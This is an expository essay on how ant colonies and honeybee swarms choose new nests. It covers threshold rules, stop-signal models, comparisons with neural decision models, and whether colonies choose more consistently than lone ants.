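In the older account, scouts commit to a site in stages. *An agent-based model of collective nest choice by the ant Temnothorax albipennis* (Pratt, Sumpter and colleagues, 2005) describes how a scout moves from assessing a site to leading tandem runs and then to carrying nestmates. She takes longer to begin recruiting if the site is poor. At the rates Pratt measured in *T. curvispinosus*, about 73% of scouts at a good site would begin recruiting within an hour, compared with 45% at a mediocre one. The good site therefore fills faster and reaches a quorum first, and carrying then widens its lead. The few scouts who visit both sites also compare them and recruit only to the better one.

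*A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making* (Robinson, Franks and colleagues, 2011) proposed a simpler rule, in which each ant has her own fixed standard. She accepts a site and recruits to it if it meets her standard, and otherwise keeps searching. Under this rule, she does not need to remember the sites she has rejected or deliberately hold back from recruiting.

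In their computer model, ants' standards varied around an average of 5. The good nest had a quality of 6 and the poor nest 4, and ants made errors in judging both. On average, a visiting ant accepted the good nest 76% of the time and the poor one 24% of the time. When only the poor nest is available, most ants reject it, search, find it again, and accept it only after several visits. An observer would see a long delay before recruitment, although the ants never decided to wait. When the good nest is also available, ants that reject the poor nest tend to find the good one and accept it, so those that recruit to the poor nest are mostly the ones that accepted it quickly. The difference in delay between the two nests then largely disappears.

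This matches the data from real ants. The experiments that found longer delays at poorer nests, including Pratt's, had all offered colonies only one new nest at a time. When a colony had a good nest 120 cm away and a poor one 30 cm away, scouts took about equally long to start recruiting to each. Franks, Hardcastle and Collins (2008) had also given colonies this kind of choice in *Can ant colonies choose a far-and-away better nest*. Colonies can choose the distant good nest even when, as Robinson and colleagues point out, the longer journey should cancel any head start from a shorter delay.

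The threshold rule can also make ants seem to compare nests when they don't. In an earlier experiment, 92% of ants that visited both a good and a poor nest recruited to the good one. In the model, 98% did, although the simulated ants could not remember any nest they had left. The match depends partly on the values that Robinson and colleagues chose for the model, so it shows only that comparison is unnecessary to explain the result. Real ants may still compare nests.

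For a more direct test, they tagged 752 ants in six colonies and gave each colony one good nest and two equally poor ones. An ant that visits the good nest and then a poor one should tend to go back to the good nest if she remembers it as the best so far. If she is following the threshold rule, she should be just as likely to come upon the other poor nest. Only 20 ants made this sequence of visits, and 11 of them went back to the good nest while 9 went to the other poor one. The split is nearly even, but 20 ants are too few to rule out a modest tendency to return.

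The timing of recruitment also fitted the threshold rule. Ants that found the good nest first typically recruited to it without visiting another, whereas ants that found a poor nest first typically visited two nests before recruiting. Robinson and colleagues could not rule out a subtler kind of comparison, in which each site an ant visits raises or lowers her standard for the next. A version of their model with this feature gave almost the same results. Lone ants of another species can compare two nests that are close together, though they may not do so during a move.

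In *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options*, Robinson, Feinerman and Franks (2014) then stopped individual ants from comparing nests. They fitted a good and a poor nest with automatic doors that read each ant's radio tag. Once an ant had entered one nest, the other nest's door would not open for her until the colony had begun carrying its members to a new home. Each of six colonies moved once with this restriction and once without it.

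The colonies did not do visibly worse with the restriction. Four chose the good nest and two split between the nests, compared with three and three without it. The median time before carrying began was 38 minutes in both cases. All the splits occurred when the nests were 10 cm apart, probably because the doors delayed followers at the end of a tandem run and many of them wandered into the wrong nest. Ants that had seen the poor nest and could not get into the good one kept searching for longer, as the threshold rule predicts.

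With only six colonies, the experiment could have missed a small benefit from individual comparison. There was also little comparison to prevent, since only 13 of the 115 active ants visited both nests even when the doors allowed it. But the trials in which no ant could visit both nests show that a colony can choose the better one without any ant having compared them. If that choice reveals a preference, no individual ant needs to have that preference.

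### Why it helps for ants to differ

The experiment with doors also suggested that some ants are consistently choosier than others. Robinson and colleagues had data from both moves on 38 ants that were active enough to switch between the nests. Eleven of them switched, or tried to, in the first move, and 6 of these did so again in the second. Of the other 27, only 5 did so in the second move. General activity did not explain the difference. *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence* describes further evidence from O'Shea-Wheller and colleagues, who found that workers differ in how long they stay in a potential nest.

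A stable standard is a modest kind of preference-like state. An ant with a high standard will reliably accept some nests and reject others, without having to rank any two of them.

*Computational model of collective nest selection by ants with heterogeneous acceptance thresholds* (Masuda, O'Shea-Wheller and colleagues, 2015) examines how such differences could affect a colony. The model has one good site, one poor site and two kinds of ant. Easily satisfied ants accept either site, and choosy ants accept only the good one. Ants at both sites are equally quick to start recruiting, which isolates the effect of the ants' standards.

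In one example, a colony of 100 ants has 30 scouts, and a fifth of all ants are choosy. Fifteen scouts go to each site. All 15 at the good site accept it, but the 3 choosy scouts at the poor site reject it and later move to the good site. The good site therefore starts with 15 supporters to the poor site's 12, and recruitment increases its lead. Masuda and colleagues proved that the good site always stays ahead in a very large colony, where chance evens out, but in a small colony the poor site can still win by luck.

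In this model, a colony would choose at random if every ant accepted either site, and it would never settle if every ant were choosy and it found only the poor site. A colony with both kinds of ant can accept a poor home when there is nothing better and still favour a good one when one is available.

### Speed, accuracy and staying together

A colony needs shelter quickly if its nest is badly damaged, but it can take its time if the nest is merely inferior. Franks and colleagues report that the ants use a lower quorum threshold in harsh conditions than in benign ones. In the formula with Pratt's values, halving T from 5.8 to 2.9 raises the chance of carrying with only 2 ants at the site from 14% to 35%. Scouts of *T. curvispinosus* also start recruiting much sooner when conditions at the old nest are severe.

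Colonies of both *T. albipennis* and *T. curvispinosus* choose less well when they hurry, as did the computer model of a honeybee swarm. Pratt suggests that *T. albipennis*, with its lower quorum and faster recruitment, may generally put more weight on speed.

The quorum also varies between colonies, though the reason is unclear. Franks and colleagues recorded quorums of 4 to 18 ants and found that larger colonies used larger quorums. But *Colony size affects collective decision making in the ant Temnothorax* (2006) reports no such relationship among natural colonies.

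Haste can also divide a colony. *Speed-cohesion trade-offs in collective decision making in ants* describes an experiment that varied how urgently 32 colonies of *T. albipennis* had to move, while keeping accuracy constant. Colonies stayed together much better when they decided slowly than when they decided quickly. This may be because two sites can both reach a low quorum before either has drawn most of the scouts, so ants start carrying nestmates to both.

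In *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants*, colonies chose more accurately when the nests differed in more ways, especially in brightness, but they took no longer to decide. The other findings show that hurrying reduces accuracy when the choice stays the same. This result doesn't conflict with them, because here the choice had become easier.

### The busiest ants

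Even among the active minority, some ants do far more than others. Richardson, Mullon and colleagues (2018), in *The influence of the few*, tagged every worker in six colonies of *T. albipennis* and recorded their tandem runs during five moves, each a week apart. On average, 29% of workers took part in a tandem run during a move, and 12% led one. The same ants tended to take part each time. Those that started early led the most runs, and they got better at leading with practice.

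Richardson and colleagues call these ants an "oligarchy", which fits their influence but could mislead about what they know. The most active leaders interacted little with one another, and each built her own following of ants that mostly favoured the same nest. In ASU News' *From ants to algorithms* (2020), Pratt says there is "no ant who knows everything". An ant can strongly affect the colony's choice just by leading many nestmates to the one site she supports.

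A few ants matter even more when a split colony has to reunite. Doering and Pratt (2019), in *Symmetry breaking and pivotal individuals during the reunification of ant colonies*, divided colonies of *T. rugatulus* evenly between two nests and then put the nests about 4 cm apart. In nine reunions between a better and a worse nest, an average of 3.4 ants did all the carrying. The first ant to start carrying made 64% of the trips. She nearly always came from the better nest and brought the others back to it. The colonies reunited there even though the queen had started in the worse nest.

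In one of these reunions, an ant from the better nest started carrying nestmates the wrong way, and three others joined her. About an hour and a half later, one of the three reversed direction, and the rest stopped. With help from two more ants, she moved the colony to the better nest.

The one ant that seems to have decided for everyone here may not have compared the two nests. She could have, because she has been inside both, unlike most scouts in an ordinary move. But an ant that belongs to a good nest and finds nestmates in a bad one could bring them home without making a comparison. Ants from the worse nest that found the better one were less likely to start carrying.

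Doering and Pratt also removed the queens from colonies and split each colony evenly between two identical nests. Within 15 hours, 18 of 32 colonies had reunited, the same number as when one nest was better or when one held the queen. In these reunions, the first ant to carry nestmates did not do an outsized share of the carrying, and she was as likely to come from the nest the colony abandoned as from the one it kept. Many ants also stopped carrying partway through, which may help prevent a deadlock between two groups moving nestmates in opposite directions.

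Colonies reunited in 14 of 16 trials when both nests were poor, but in only 4 of 16 when both were mediocre. In either case the colony had no apparent reason to favour one nest. A colony can evidently settle on one of two homes without having preferred it beforehand, so a single choice is weak evidence of a preference.

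## The mathematics of competing sites, and the comparison with brains

Like an ant colony split between two identical nests, a honeybee swarm that finds two equally good cavities needs to get all its members into one of them. *A Mechanism for Value-Sensitive Decision-Making* (Pais, Hogan and colleagues, 2013) analyses a model of a swarm in this position. The model predicts when the scouts' behaviour will break the tie and when the swarm will stay undecided.

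### How support for a site changes

The model tracks groups of scouts rather than individual bees. Let a be the share of scouts committed to site A, b the share committed to site B, and u the share committed to neither, so u = 1 − a − b. Support for A changes at the rate

da/dt = γu − αa + ρau − σab

and support for B follows the same equation with a and b swapped. Each term describes one kind of behaviour:

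- Discovery (γu): uncommitted scouts find site A for themselves and start advertising it.
- Abandonment (αa): supporters of A lose interest and become uncommitted.
- Recruitment (ρau): supporters of A win over uncommitted scouts by dancing. This goes fastest when there are many dancers and many scouts free to follow them.
- Stop signals (σab): supporters of B stop supporters of A from dancing. A stopped scout becomes uncommitted and does not join B.

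Pais and colleagues tie the first three terms to a site's value, v, by setting γ and ρ equal to v and α equal to 1/v. Scouts take up a site with v = 3 three times as readily as one with v = 1, and on average they stay committed to the better site three times as long. The units are arbitrary. The strength of stop signalling, σ, is the same for every site.

The model simplifies a real swarm considerably. It treats the scouts as a very large crowd in which any bee may meet any other. Its scouts also have a constant chance of giving up, whereas a real scout's dances get shorter from trip to trip.

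### When a deadlock breaks

Suppose both sites have the same value. To find out whether a small lead for A will grow, subtract the equation for b from the equation for a. The discovery terms cancel, and so do the stop-signal terms, because each group loses σab. This leaves

d(a − b)/dt = (vu − 1/v)(a − b)

The lead grows if vu is greater than 1/v, or equivalently if u is greater than 1/v². Otherwise it shrinks, and the swarm returns to an even split.

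Stop signals drop out of this equation, but they break the deadlock indirectly by increasing u. They take equal numbers of scouts from both groups and return them to the uncommitted pool. The larger group has more dancers, so it then recruits more of these scouts. If enough scouts are uncommitted, this advantage outweighs the larger group's greater losses from abandonment.

The critical strength of stop signalling is the one at which u is exactly 1/v² when the groups are equal. Each group then has half of the remaining scouts, so a = (v² − 1)/2v². Recruitment exactly makes up for abandonment at this point, so discovery has to balance stop signals, which gives 1/v = σa². Substituting for a gives

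σ = 4v³/(v² − 1)²

Below this value the deadlock is stable, and above it the swarm moves towards one site or the other. The formula applies when v is greater than 1. The critical strength falls as v rises, so it takes less stop signalling to break a tie between good sites than between poor ones.

A swarm with σ = 2 stays deadlocked between two sites of value 2, because its stop signalling is weaker than the critical strength of 32/9, or about 3.56. About 41% of scouts are committed to each site and 19% are uncommitted. If both sites have value 3, the critical strength falls to 108/64, or about 1.69, so the deadlock is unstable and chance decides which site pulls ahead. Under these equations, the swarm settles with about 62% of scouts on one site and 27% on the other.

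After a deadlock breaks, the leading group must still reach a quorum before the swarm has made a decision. If the quorum were 70% of scouts, the swarm in the second example would fall short. Doubling σ to 4 would give the leading site about 78% of the scouts and the other site 11%.

The result also depends on scouts aiming their stop signals at rivals, as real scouts mostly do. If they stopped supporters of their own site just as often, the larger group would receive more signals per dancer than it does now, and its lead would grow at the rate vu − 1/v − σ(a + b). This rate is always negative at a steady even split. New discoverers are joining each group there, so for the groups to stay the same size, the other three processes together must shrink each group as fast as discoverers add to it. Those processes shrink any lead in the same way, so the deadlock would persist however strong the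 signals were.

### Waiting for a better site

Deadlock can be useful when both sites are poor, because scouts might find something better if the swarm waits a few hours. Uncommitted scouts can keep searching during the wait. With σ = 2, they make up 12% of scouts at an even split between sites of value 3, 19% at value 2 and 26% at value 1.5. In a simulation by Pais and colleagues, the swarm stayed deadlocked between two poor sites until scouts discovered a better third site, which it then chose.

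If both sites are good, a colony gains little by waiting, so it makes sense to pick one at random. Pais and colleagues call this value sensitivity, because the outcome depends on how good the sites are as well as on the difference between them.

A swarm's supply of honey limits how long it can wait. Pais and colleagues suggest that scouts could deal with this by gradually increasing their stop signalling. A swarm deadlocked between two sites of value 2 would choose one once σ passed 3.56. This makes sense because a better site that hasn't turned up after a long search probably isn't there. The model does not show that bees actually do this.

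The swarm's patience also depends on there being two sites. With only one site of value 2, there would be no stop signals between rival scouts, and the equations predict that about 88% of scouts would support it. A swarm with a quorum low enough to choose between two sites of value 3 would therefore accept a single site of value 2, but keep waiting if it found two of them. In the model, then, whether a swarm accepts a site depends partly on what else its scouts have found, so it has no fixed minimum standard.

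In the threshold rule for *Temnothorax*, each ant has her own standard for accepting a nest, but no scout in this model has a standard for when a tie between two sites is worth breaking. The strength of stop signalling and the rates at which scouts discover, advertise and abandon sites together determine that standard. If it counts as a preference-like state, it is more natural to attribute it to the swarm than to any scout.

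When the sites differ in value, the swarm in the model usually favours the better one. If stop signalling is weak, there is one stable state, in which the better site has more supporters, though perhaps not enough for a quorum. Stronger signalling increases its lead. If the signalling is stronger still and the sites are fairly similar, a second stable state appears in which the worse site leads. The swarm may then choose the worse site if that site gains an early lead by chance.

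In this range, the swarm's choice also depends on its history. Suppose A starts better and wins most of the scouts, and then B gradually becomes slightly better. The swarm can stay with A until B is ahead by a clear margin. Two swarms facing the same pair of sites could therefore favour different ones, even if all their scouts judged quality the same way.

### More than two sites

Scouts often find more than two sites. Reina, Marshall and colleagues (2017) proved in *Model of the best-of-N nest-site selection process in honeybees* that, with the original model's settings, a swarm can never break a deadlock between three equal sites, however strong its stop signals are.

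The earlier subtraction helps to explain this. With a third group of size c, A's lead over B grows at the rate vu − 1/v − σc. Supporters of the third site stop more dancers from the larger of the other two groups because they meet more of them. Stronger signals free more scouts for recruitment, but they also strengthen this levelling effect.

Reina and colleagues solved the problem by adjusting recruitment along with stop signals. In their model, a ratio r measures how much scouts signal to one another compared with how readily they discover and abandon sites on their own. With three sites of value 5, the swarm stays deadlocked at r = 1 and always chooses one at r = 10. At r = 3, both deadlock and a choice are stable, so the outcome depends on whether one site gains a big enough lead by chance.

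The solution adds the assumption that scouts from better sites also give more stop signals. Pais and colleagues had kept σ the same for all sites because their earlier work indicated that it should not depend on a site's value.

More signalling breaks ties but can lead to mistakes. If one site is twice as good as the other two, the swarm always favours it when r is low, but may choose a worse one when r is high. If the other two are 90% as good, the best site still leads when r is low, but with fewer than half of the scouts. Reina and colleagues therefore suggest starting with little signalling and increasing it over time. The best site would first gain a small lead, which would then grow until the swarm reached a decision. If the other two are 97% as good, no value of r ensures the best choice, but the swarm would lose very little by choosing one of them.

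The signalling needed to break a tie grows roughly with the square of the number of equal sites, so a swarm could be unable to choose if there are too many. This may rarely matter in the wild, because a swarm is unlikely to find many equally good cavities at once.

### Independent judgement and shared information

These models assume that a site's value affects how scouts behave. List, Elsholtz and Seeley (2008), in *Independence and interdependence in collective decision making*, examined what happens when scouts judge sites badly or not at all. They started from Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority votes. If each juror independently has a 60% chance of being right, a majority of three is right about 65% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. The errors tend to cancel out unless the jurors all make the same ones.

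Scouts are not independent in this way, because dances affect where they go. List and colleagues simulated 200 individual scouts choosing among five sites of quality 3, 5, 7, 9 and 10. In each period, the chance that an idle scout finds site j and dances for it is

p = (1 − λ)π + λf

Here π is a scout's chance of finding the site unaided, f is the share of scouts already dancing for it, and λ is how much the dances influence her, from 0 (she ignores them) to 1 (she visits only advertised sites). In the basic version, each scout judges the site for herself and dances longer the better she thinks it is.

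List and colleagues ran each combination of settings 250 times. They counted a win if a site had more than twice the support of any other and over a fifth of all scouts were dancing. The best site won this many times:

| Influence of dances | Accurate scouts | Inaccurate scouts |
|---|---:|---:|
| High (λ = 0.8) | 246 | 199 |
| Medium (λ = 0.5) | 104 | 94 |
| Low (λ = 0.2) | 11 | 7 |

The inaccurate scouts typically judged the best site's quality to be anywhere between about 4 and 27, when it was really 10. Even so, they did better with a lot of communication than accurate scouts did with a moderate amount. When the best site failed to win, there was usually no clear winner. With accurate scouts and little communication, the best site still had the most support 176 times. So in this model, communication mainly turns a slight lead into a clear one.

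When scouts copied one another's dances without judging the sites, the swarm could still reach agreement, but on whichever site happened to gain support early. In one run, support surged for the second-worst site. Agreement alone is therefore poor evidence that a swarm has a belief-like state about which site is best, because such a state has to track how good the sites are. Real scouts inspect the sites, which helps connect the swarm's choice to site quality.

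This model has no stop signals, so a swarm does not need them to choose the better of two unequal sites. Galla (2010) analysed a simplified version mathematically in *Independence and interdependence in the nest-site choice by honeybee swarms*. According to Reina and colleagues, swarms in Galla's model chose the best site more reliably when bees influenced each other more. In their own model, too much signalling made swarms less reliable. The two results are compatible because signalling only recruits bees in Galla's model, but also stops them in Reina and colleagues' model.

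March-Pons, Pastor-Satorras and Miguel (2024), in *Non-linear inhibitory responses enhance performance in collective decision-making*, added stop signals to the same basic model. They questioned the usual assumption that the effect of stop signals is proportional to the number of bees sending them. Because real stop signals work mainly by adding up, as *Responsiveness to inhibitory signals changes as a function of colony size* notes, they made the signals weak until about 30% of scouts supported the senders' site.

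With sites of quality 9 and 10, the new rule made decisions faster and more unanimous, but the swarm chose the better site less often. Both groups could grow undisturbed until one reached the threshold and began to suppress the other, even if its own site was worse. March-Pons and colleagues rated overall performance by multiplying the final support for the better site by the chance of choosing it, then dividing by the time taken. The new rule usually scored higher, but accuracy might matter more to a swarm that had plenty of time or faced a larger difference in quality.

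### Accumulators in the brain

Psychologists and neuroscientists use similar equations to describe simple choices, such as judging whether dots on a screen are drifting left or right. In the leaky competing accumulator model, one population of neurons gathers evidence for "left" and another for "right". The activity x of one population changes at the rate

dx/dt = I − kx − wy

plus random noise. I is the incoming evidence, k is the rate at which activity leaks away, and w is how strongly the other population, with activity y, inhibits this one. The brain makes a choice when either population reaches a threshold.

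Each part of this model has a counterpart in a swarm. Incoming evidence corresponds to discovery, leakage to abandonment, inhibition to stop signals, and the threshold to a quorum. Recruitment has no counterpart in this simple version, although in some neural models a population of neurons can excite itself.

Subtracting one neural equation from the other shows that, with equal evidence for both options, a lead grows at the rate (w − k)(x − y). Whether a tie breaks therefore depends only on whether inhibition (w) is stronger than leakage (k), not on the strength of the evidence. But in the bee model, it depends on the value of the sites.

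If inhibition and leakage are equal, the difference between the two populations becomes a running total of the evidence for one option over the other. This is called the drift-diffusion model. For a choice between two options with steady but noisy evidence, it is optimal in the statistical sense that it gives the shortest average decision time for any chosen error rate.

*On optimal decision-making in brains and social insect colonies* (Marshall, Dornhaus and colleagues, 2009) found that an insect colony could in theory achieve the same optimum. In its model, this requires scouts committed to one site to switch directly to the other. The paper predicted that colonies would work this way, but honeybee scouts that are stopped become uncommitted instead.

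The biologists who reported scouts' stop signals in 2012 also found a mathematical problem with direct switching. If scouts abandon sites at even a low rate, a swarm choosing between two equal sites ends in permanent deadlock. Suppose 60 scouts support A, 40 support B, and a tenth of each group switches. A loses six and gains four, so its lead falls from 20 to 16. Further switching keeps shrinking the lead, whereas stop signals aimed at a rival site's scouts can widen it.

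The model that replaced direct switching does not appear to be statistically optimal. Pais and colleagues found cases in which adding a stable state at the worse site made decisions faster without reducing their accuracy. That would be impossible if the original process were already optimal.

But the statistical optimum may be the wrong goal for a swarm. By that standard all wrong choices are equally bad, whereas a swarm has to live in the site it chooses. It loses little by choosing a site of value 9 over one of value 10, and could lose more by spending hours telling them apart. *When natural selection should optimize speed-accuracy trade-offs* notes that only the difference in value between options affects decisions in the classic drift-diffusion model, while in the bee model it also matters how good the options are.

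Models of neurons have also helped researchers model swarms. In *Multi-agent decision-making dynamics inspired by honeybees*, Gray, Franci and colleagues (2017) adapted equations from Hopfield networks, simple models of connected neurons, to reproduce the swarm's sensitivity to value. Their model specifies which members can observe which others, so it doesn't assume that everyone mixes with everyone. A group can still break ties as long as every member can influence every other, directly or through others.

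### Laws of perception

If swarms and brains choose in similar ways, they might also show similar patterns of speed and error. Psychologists have found several such patterns in people and animals. One is Weber's law, which holds that the smallest difference we can reliably notice is a fixed fraction of the size of what we are comparing. For example, someone who can only just tell 10 grams from 11 can only just tell 100 grams from 110.

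Reina, Bose and colleagues (2018), in *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism*, looked for these patterns in simulations of the model with the signalling ratio r. The smallest difference in value that the swarm could reliably detect grew in proportion to the average value of the sites, as Weber's law requires. More signalling made the swarm worse at telling sites apart. Having fewer bees did too, because chance then had a larger effect.

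The model also followed Piéron's law, under which reaction time falls as a power of the stimulus's strength. Swarms chose faster when the sites were better. This is not very surprising, because earlier work cited by Reina and colleagues shows that accumulators always fit Piéron's law if they gather evidence at a rate proportional to the stimulus.

The simulated swarm matches a third law, the Hick-Hyman law, less closely. This law relates reaction time to the amount of information a choice involves. In its best-known form, time grows with the logarithm of the number of options, so each extra option adds less time than the one before. In the simulated swarm, time grew exponentially, so each extra option added more. Reina and colleagues count this as agreement because they allow the amount of information to depend on the number of options in different ways, but the pattern is quite unlike the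 familiar one in human reaction times.

These results all come from simulated bees, and Reina and colleagues present them as predictions for experiments on real swarms. The one earlier test they mention, on the ant *Temnothorax albipennis*, did not find Weber's law. They suggest that ants may face less pressure to choose well the first time because a split colony can reunite at the better nest.

Even if real swarms obeyed these laws, that would not be strong evidence that they have minds. Slime moulds and other single-celled organisms show some of the same patterns without neurons. It is more likely that many systems that weigh noisy signals against each other behave this way, whatever they are made of.

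### Shared computation and shared minds

In both swarms and brains, groups of units build up support for competing options, lose some of it over time, inhibit one another and trigger a choice when support reaches a threshold. Biologists looked for inhibition between groups of scouts partly because it was important in models of the brain, and they found it.

This supports the claim that a swarm and a brain can carry out the same kind of computation, but it doesn't follow that a swarm believes or prefers anything. As Pais and colleagues point out, their equations have the same form as those for chemical reactions, so the network of molecules inside a single cell could follow them too. If following the equations were enough to have preferences, such a cell would have preferences about which sugar to digest. Some people might accept that, but it would need a separate argument.

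The brain models have the same gap. They explain how activity in two populations of neurons leads to a choice, but not why the choice expresses what a person believes. We were confident that people have beliefs before anyone wrote these equations, but we have no such confidence about swarms.

The comparison also doesn't settle whether the swarm or its bees would have the beliefs and preferences. Even if a swarm is like a brain, its bees may have attitudes of their own. The equations describe only how many scouts support each site, so they would be the same whether a scout was a simple switch or an animal with a belief-like state about the cavity she had just explored. Unlike a neuron, a scout can inspect a cavity, remember where it is and fly back to it.

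Behaviour may be better evidence than the form of the equations. *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals* (Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik, 2018) tested two models of vertebrate choice on both colonies and lone ants, which makes it possible to compare how a colony chooses with how one of its members does.

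## Whether colonies have more consistent preferences than their members

Biologists can give a colony and a lone ant the same choice of nests. They separate a scout from her colony, give her a few pieces of brood, and take the roof off her nest. She then has to find a new nest and carry the brood there by herself. She may differ from a colony in how often she picks the better nest, how long she takes, and how consistent her choices are. Consistency bears most directly on preference, because a preference-like state is a stable disposition, and a chooser whose ranking shifts for no good reason seems to lack one.

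### Consistency and decoys

Economists call a chooser rational if its choices are consistent with one another, even if they are unwise. A colony that always preferred flooded nests to dry ones could therefore count as rational. One requirement, called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, is that adding a third option should not change how the chooser ranks the first two. For example, someone who prefers soup to salad should not switch to salad because a sandwich is also available. Another requirement, called transitivity, is that a chooser that prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C.

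People often change their ranking of two options when someone adds a decoy, an inferior option that resembles one of them. To test this on ants, experimenters need two nests that are hard to choose between. *Temnothorax* ants like dark interiors and narrow entrances, so suppose nest A is dark with a wide entrance and nest B is bright with a narrow one. The decoy has the same narrow entrance as B but is even brighter. B is plainly better than the decoy, while A is darker than the decoy but has a wider entrance. If an ant or colony judges nests by comparing them, the decoy may make B look more attractive. A decoy as dark as A but with an even wider entrance should favour A instead.

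Edwards and Pratt (2009) gave whole colonies this kind of choice in *Rationality in collective decision-making by ant colonies*. According to Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals*, 26 colonies split about equally between the two nests without a decoy, and adding decoys had no effect.

A sample of this size could easily miss a modest effect. Suppose a decoy raised the share of colonies choosing B from 50% to 65%. In a single test of 26 colonies, about 17 would then choose B, but the usual statistical test could rule out an even split only if at least 19 did. The chance of 19 or more choosing B would be only about one in four.

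An even split also doesn't show what each colony prefers. Half the colonies might reliably prefer A and half B, or every colony might effectively choose at random. If decoys have no effect, the overall split stays the same in both cases. To tell them apart, we would need to see whether each colony repeats its choice when tested again.

*Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals* (Sasaki and Pratt, 2011) provides stronger evidence by directly comparing colonies with isolated ants. Both were given the same difficult choice between two nests. After experiencing an unattractive decoy, the isolated ants switched which nest they preferred, but the colonies did not. Because the decoys changed the isolated ants' choices, it is harder to attribute the colonies' consistency to weak decoys.

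The colonies cannot have achieved this just by averaging out their members' errors. Comparing a decoy with B biases ants in the same direction, so averaging their judgments would not remove the bias.

A more likely explanation is that few ants in a colony compare the nests. A decoy cannot sway an ant that has never visited it. An ant that follows the threshold rule, accepting any nest that meets her own standard, should also judge a nest the same way whatever else she has seen. Robinson and colleagues suggest that this rule could make groups more rational. In the simulations in *Nature of collective decision-making by simple yes/no decision units*, a third, inferior option affected the choices of some individual units but did not change the group's preference between the other two.

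A lone ant with a fixed standard would also resist decoys, so the isolated ants must not have used one. Perhaps each nest they visited raised or lowered their standard for the next. An ant that had just left a very bright decoy might then find nest B more acceptable.

Decoys do not always change lone insects' preferences, though. Armand, Herrnberger and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence of a decoy effect in bees*, tested 92 bumblebees with two clusters of artificial flowers, one blue and one purple, that offered equal amounts of sugar solution. For 61 of the bees, one cluster also had two yellow flowers that held only water. The bees soon learned to avoid the yellow flowers but did not come to prefer the cluster that contained them. Earlier results were mixed. For example, some decoys had shifted honeybees' choices and others had not. So the contrast between lone ants and colonies in one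 experiment may not hold for other insects or other tasks.

### Many nests, and easy choices

Having too many options can also lead to worse choices. In *Groups have a larger cognitive capacity than individuals* (2012), Sasaki and Pratt gave colonies and isolated ants either two nests, one good and one poor, or eight nests, four of each. Isolated ants usually chose the good nest when they had two options. With eight, they chose a good nest only 50% of the time, Science News reports, as we would expect from random choice. Colonies did equally well with two nests and with eight.

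The lone ants favoured the good nest design over the poor one when there was one of each, but showed no preference when there were more copies of both. Psychologists call this kind of failure choice overload. It makes the ants' choices inconsistent as well as less accurate.

Sasaki and Pratt traced the difference to how many nests each ant had to assess. A lone ant has to visit many nests to cover the options, whereas an ant in a colony visits only one or two. If 30 scouts each visit one or two of the eight nests at random, each nest gets an average of five or six inspections. The colony can therefore assess every nest without any scout having to keep track of more than two.

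Colonies do not always choose better than lone ants. In *Ant colonies outperform individuals when a sensory discrimination task is difficult*, Sasaki, Granovskiy and colleagues (2013) varied the difference in quality between two nests. Colonies chose better when the nests were closely matched, but National Geographic reports that lone ants outperformed colonies when one nest was clearly better.

This makes sense because a lone ant that has visited two very different nests can hardly mistake the worse one for the better. In a colony, most scouts have seen only one nest, and some will accept a poor nest because they know of no other. If several scouts find the poor nest early, they can recruit support for it before other scouts have brought many ants to the better one. When the nests are nearly equal, a lone ant's errors of judgement matter more, and the colony gains from pooling many judgements.

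### How long a choice takes

How long an ant or colony takes to choose can be evidence of how it chooses. Sasaki and colleagues used decision times to test the two models of vertebrate choice on 90 colonies of *T. rugatulus* and 92 lone ants from other colonies.

In the tug-of-war model, the chooser compares the options directly and picks one once the evidence for it exceeds the evidence for the other by a set amount. Comparison takes time, so choosing between two nests should take longer than accepting a single one.

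The sequential choice model is more like a race. The chooser gathers evidence about each option separately and takes whichever reaches a threshold first. A second option should therefore make decisions faster. Suppose a chooser takes either 60 or 120 minutes to accept a good nest on its own, with equal probability, and either 90 or 180 minutes to accept a poor one. If both nests are available, there are four equally likely races:

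- Good 60, poor 90: the good nest wins after 60 minutes.
- Good 60, poor 180: the good nest wins after 60 minutes.
- Good 120, poor 90: the poor nest wins after 90 minutes.
- Good 120, poor 180: the good nest wins after 120 minutes.

On average, the good nest takes 90 minutes when it is alone and 80 when it wins a race, while the poor nest takes 135 minutes alone and 90 when it wins. The poor nest's average falls much further because it can win only when it happens to be quick, which leaves its slow times out of the average. The good nest wins three races out of four, even though no comparison takes place.

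Sasaki and colleagues offered each subject a good nest with a 2 mm entrance, a poor nest with a 5.5 mm entrance, or both. They timed each move from the removal of the old nest's roof until the last piece of brood was in the new nest. The table compares the times when two nests were available with the times when only one was.

| Choices compared | Lone ants | Colonies |
|---|---|---|
| All choices | Slower with two nests | Faster with two nests |
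| Only the poor nest | No clear difference | Faster with two nests |
| Only the good nest | Slower with two nests | No clear difference |

The tug-of-war model fit the lone ants better, and the race model fit the colonies better. The evidence is only moderately strong. Across all choices, the difference was barely statistically significant in both groups (p = 0.04). When both nests were available, fewer than ten colonies chose the poor one, so the result for those choices depends on very few cases.

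The lone ants' times also suggest that they remembered nests they had left. In Robinson and colleagues' simulation of the threshold rule, an ant accepts a good nest on 76% of visits and a poor one on 24%. With only one nest available, she would need an average of 1.3 visits to accept the good nest or 4.2 to accept the poor one, which averages about 2.7 across the two cases. With both nests available, she would need an average of only 2 visits if she was equally likely to visit either and remembered nothing. An ant without memory should therefore have been faster with two nests, but the real ants were slower. They may have been comparing nests, an ability that scouts in a colony rarely have reason to use.

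Colonies might have been slower if their scouts interfered with one another, as honeybee scouts do with stop signals, so we cannot assume that a honeybee swarm would also choose faster with two sites. *Temnothorax* ants may have a similar signal. When a *T. albipennis* scout meets a disturbance in a possible nest, she marks the nest with a scent from glands in her jaws, and the scent makes the nest less attractive to other ants. It is unclear whether the ants use this scent in ordinary moves, and Sasaki and colleagues found no sign in the timings that any such signal was slowing the colonies.

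Sasaki, Stott and Pratt (2019) later compared easier and harder choices in *Rational time investment during collective decision making in Temnothorax ants*. They reasoned that a sensible chooser should spend less time on a choice between similar options, since it loses little by choosing wrong. People tend to spend more time on such choices. Lone *T. albipennis* ants also took longer to move when the two nests were more similar, but colonies moved faster when the nests were more similar.

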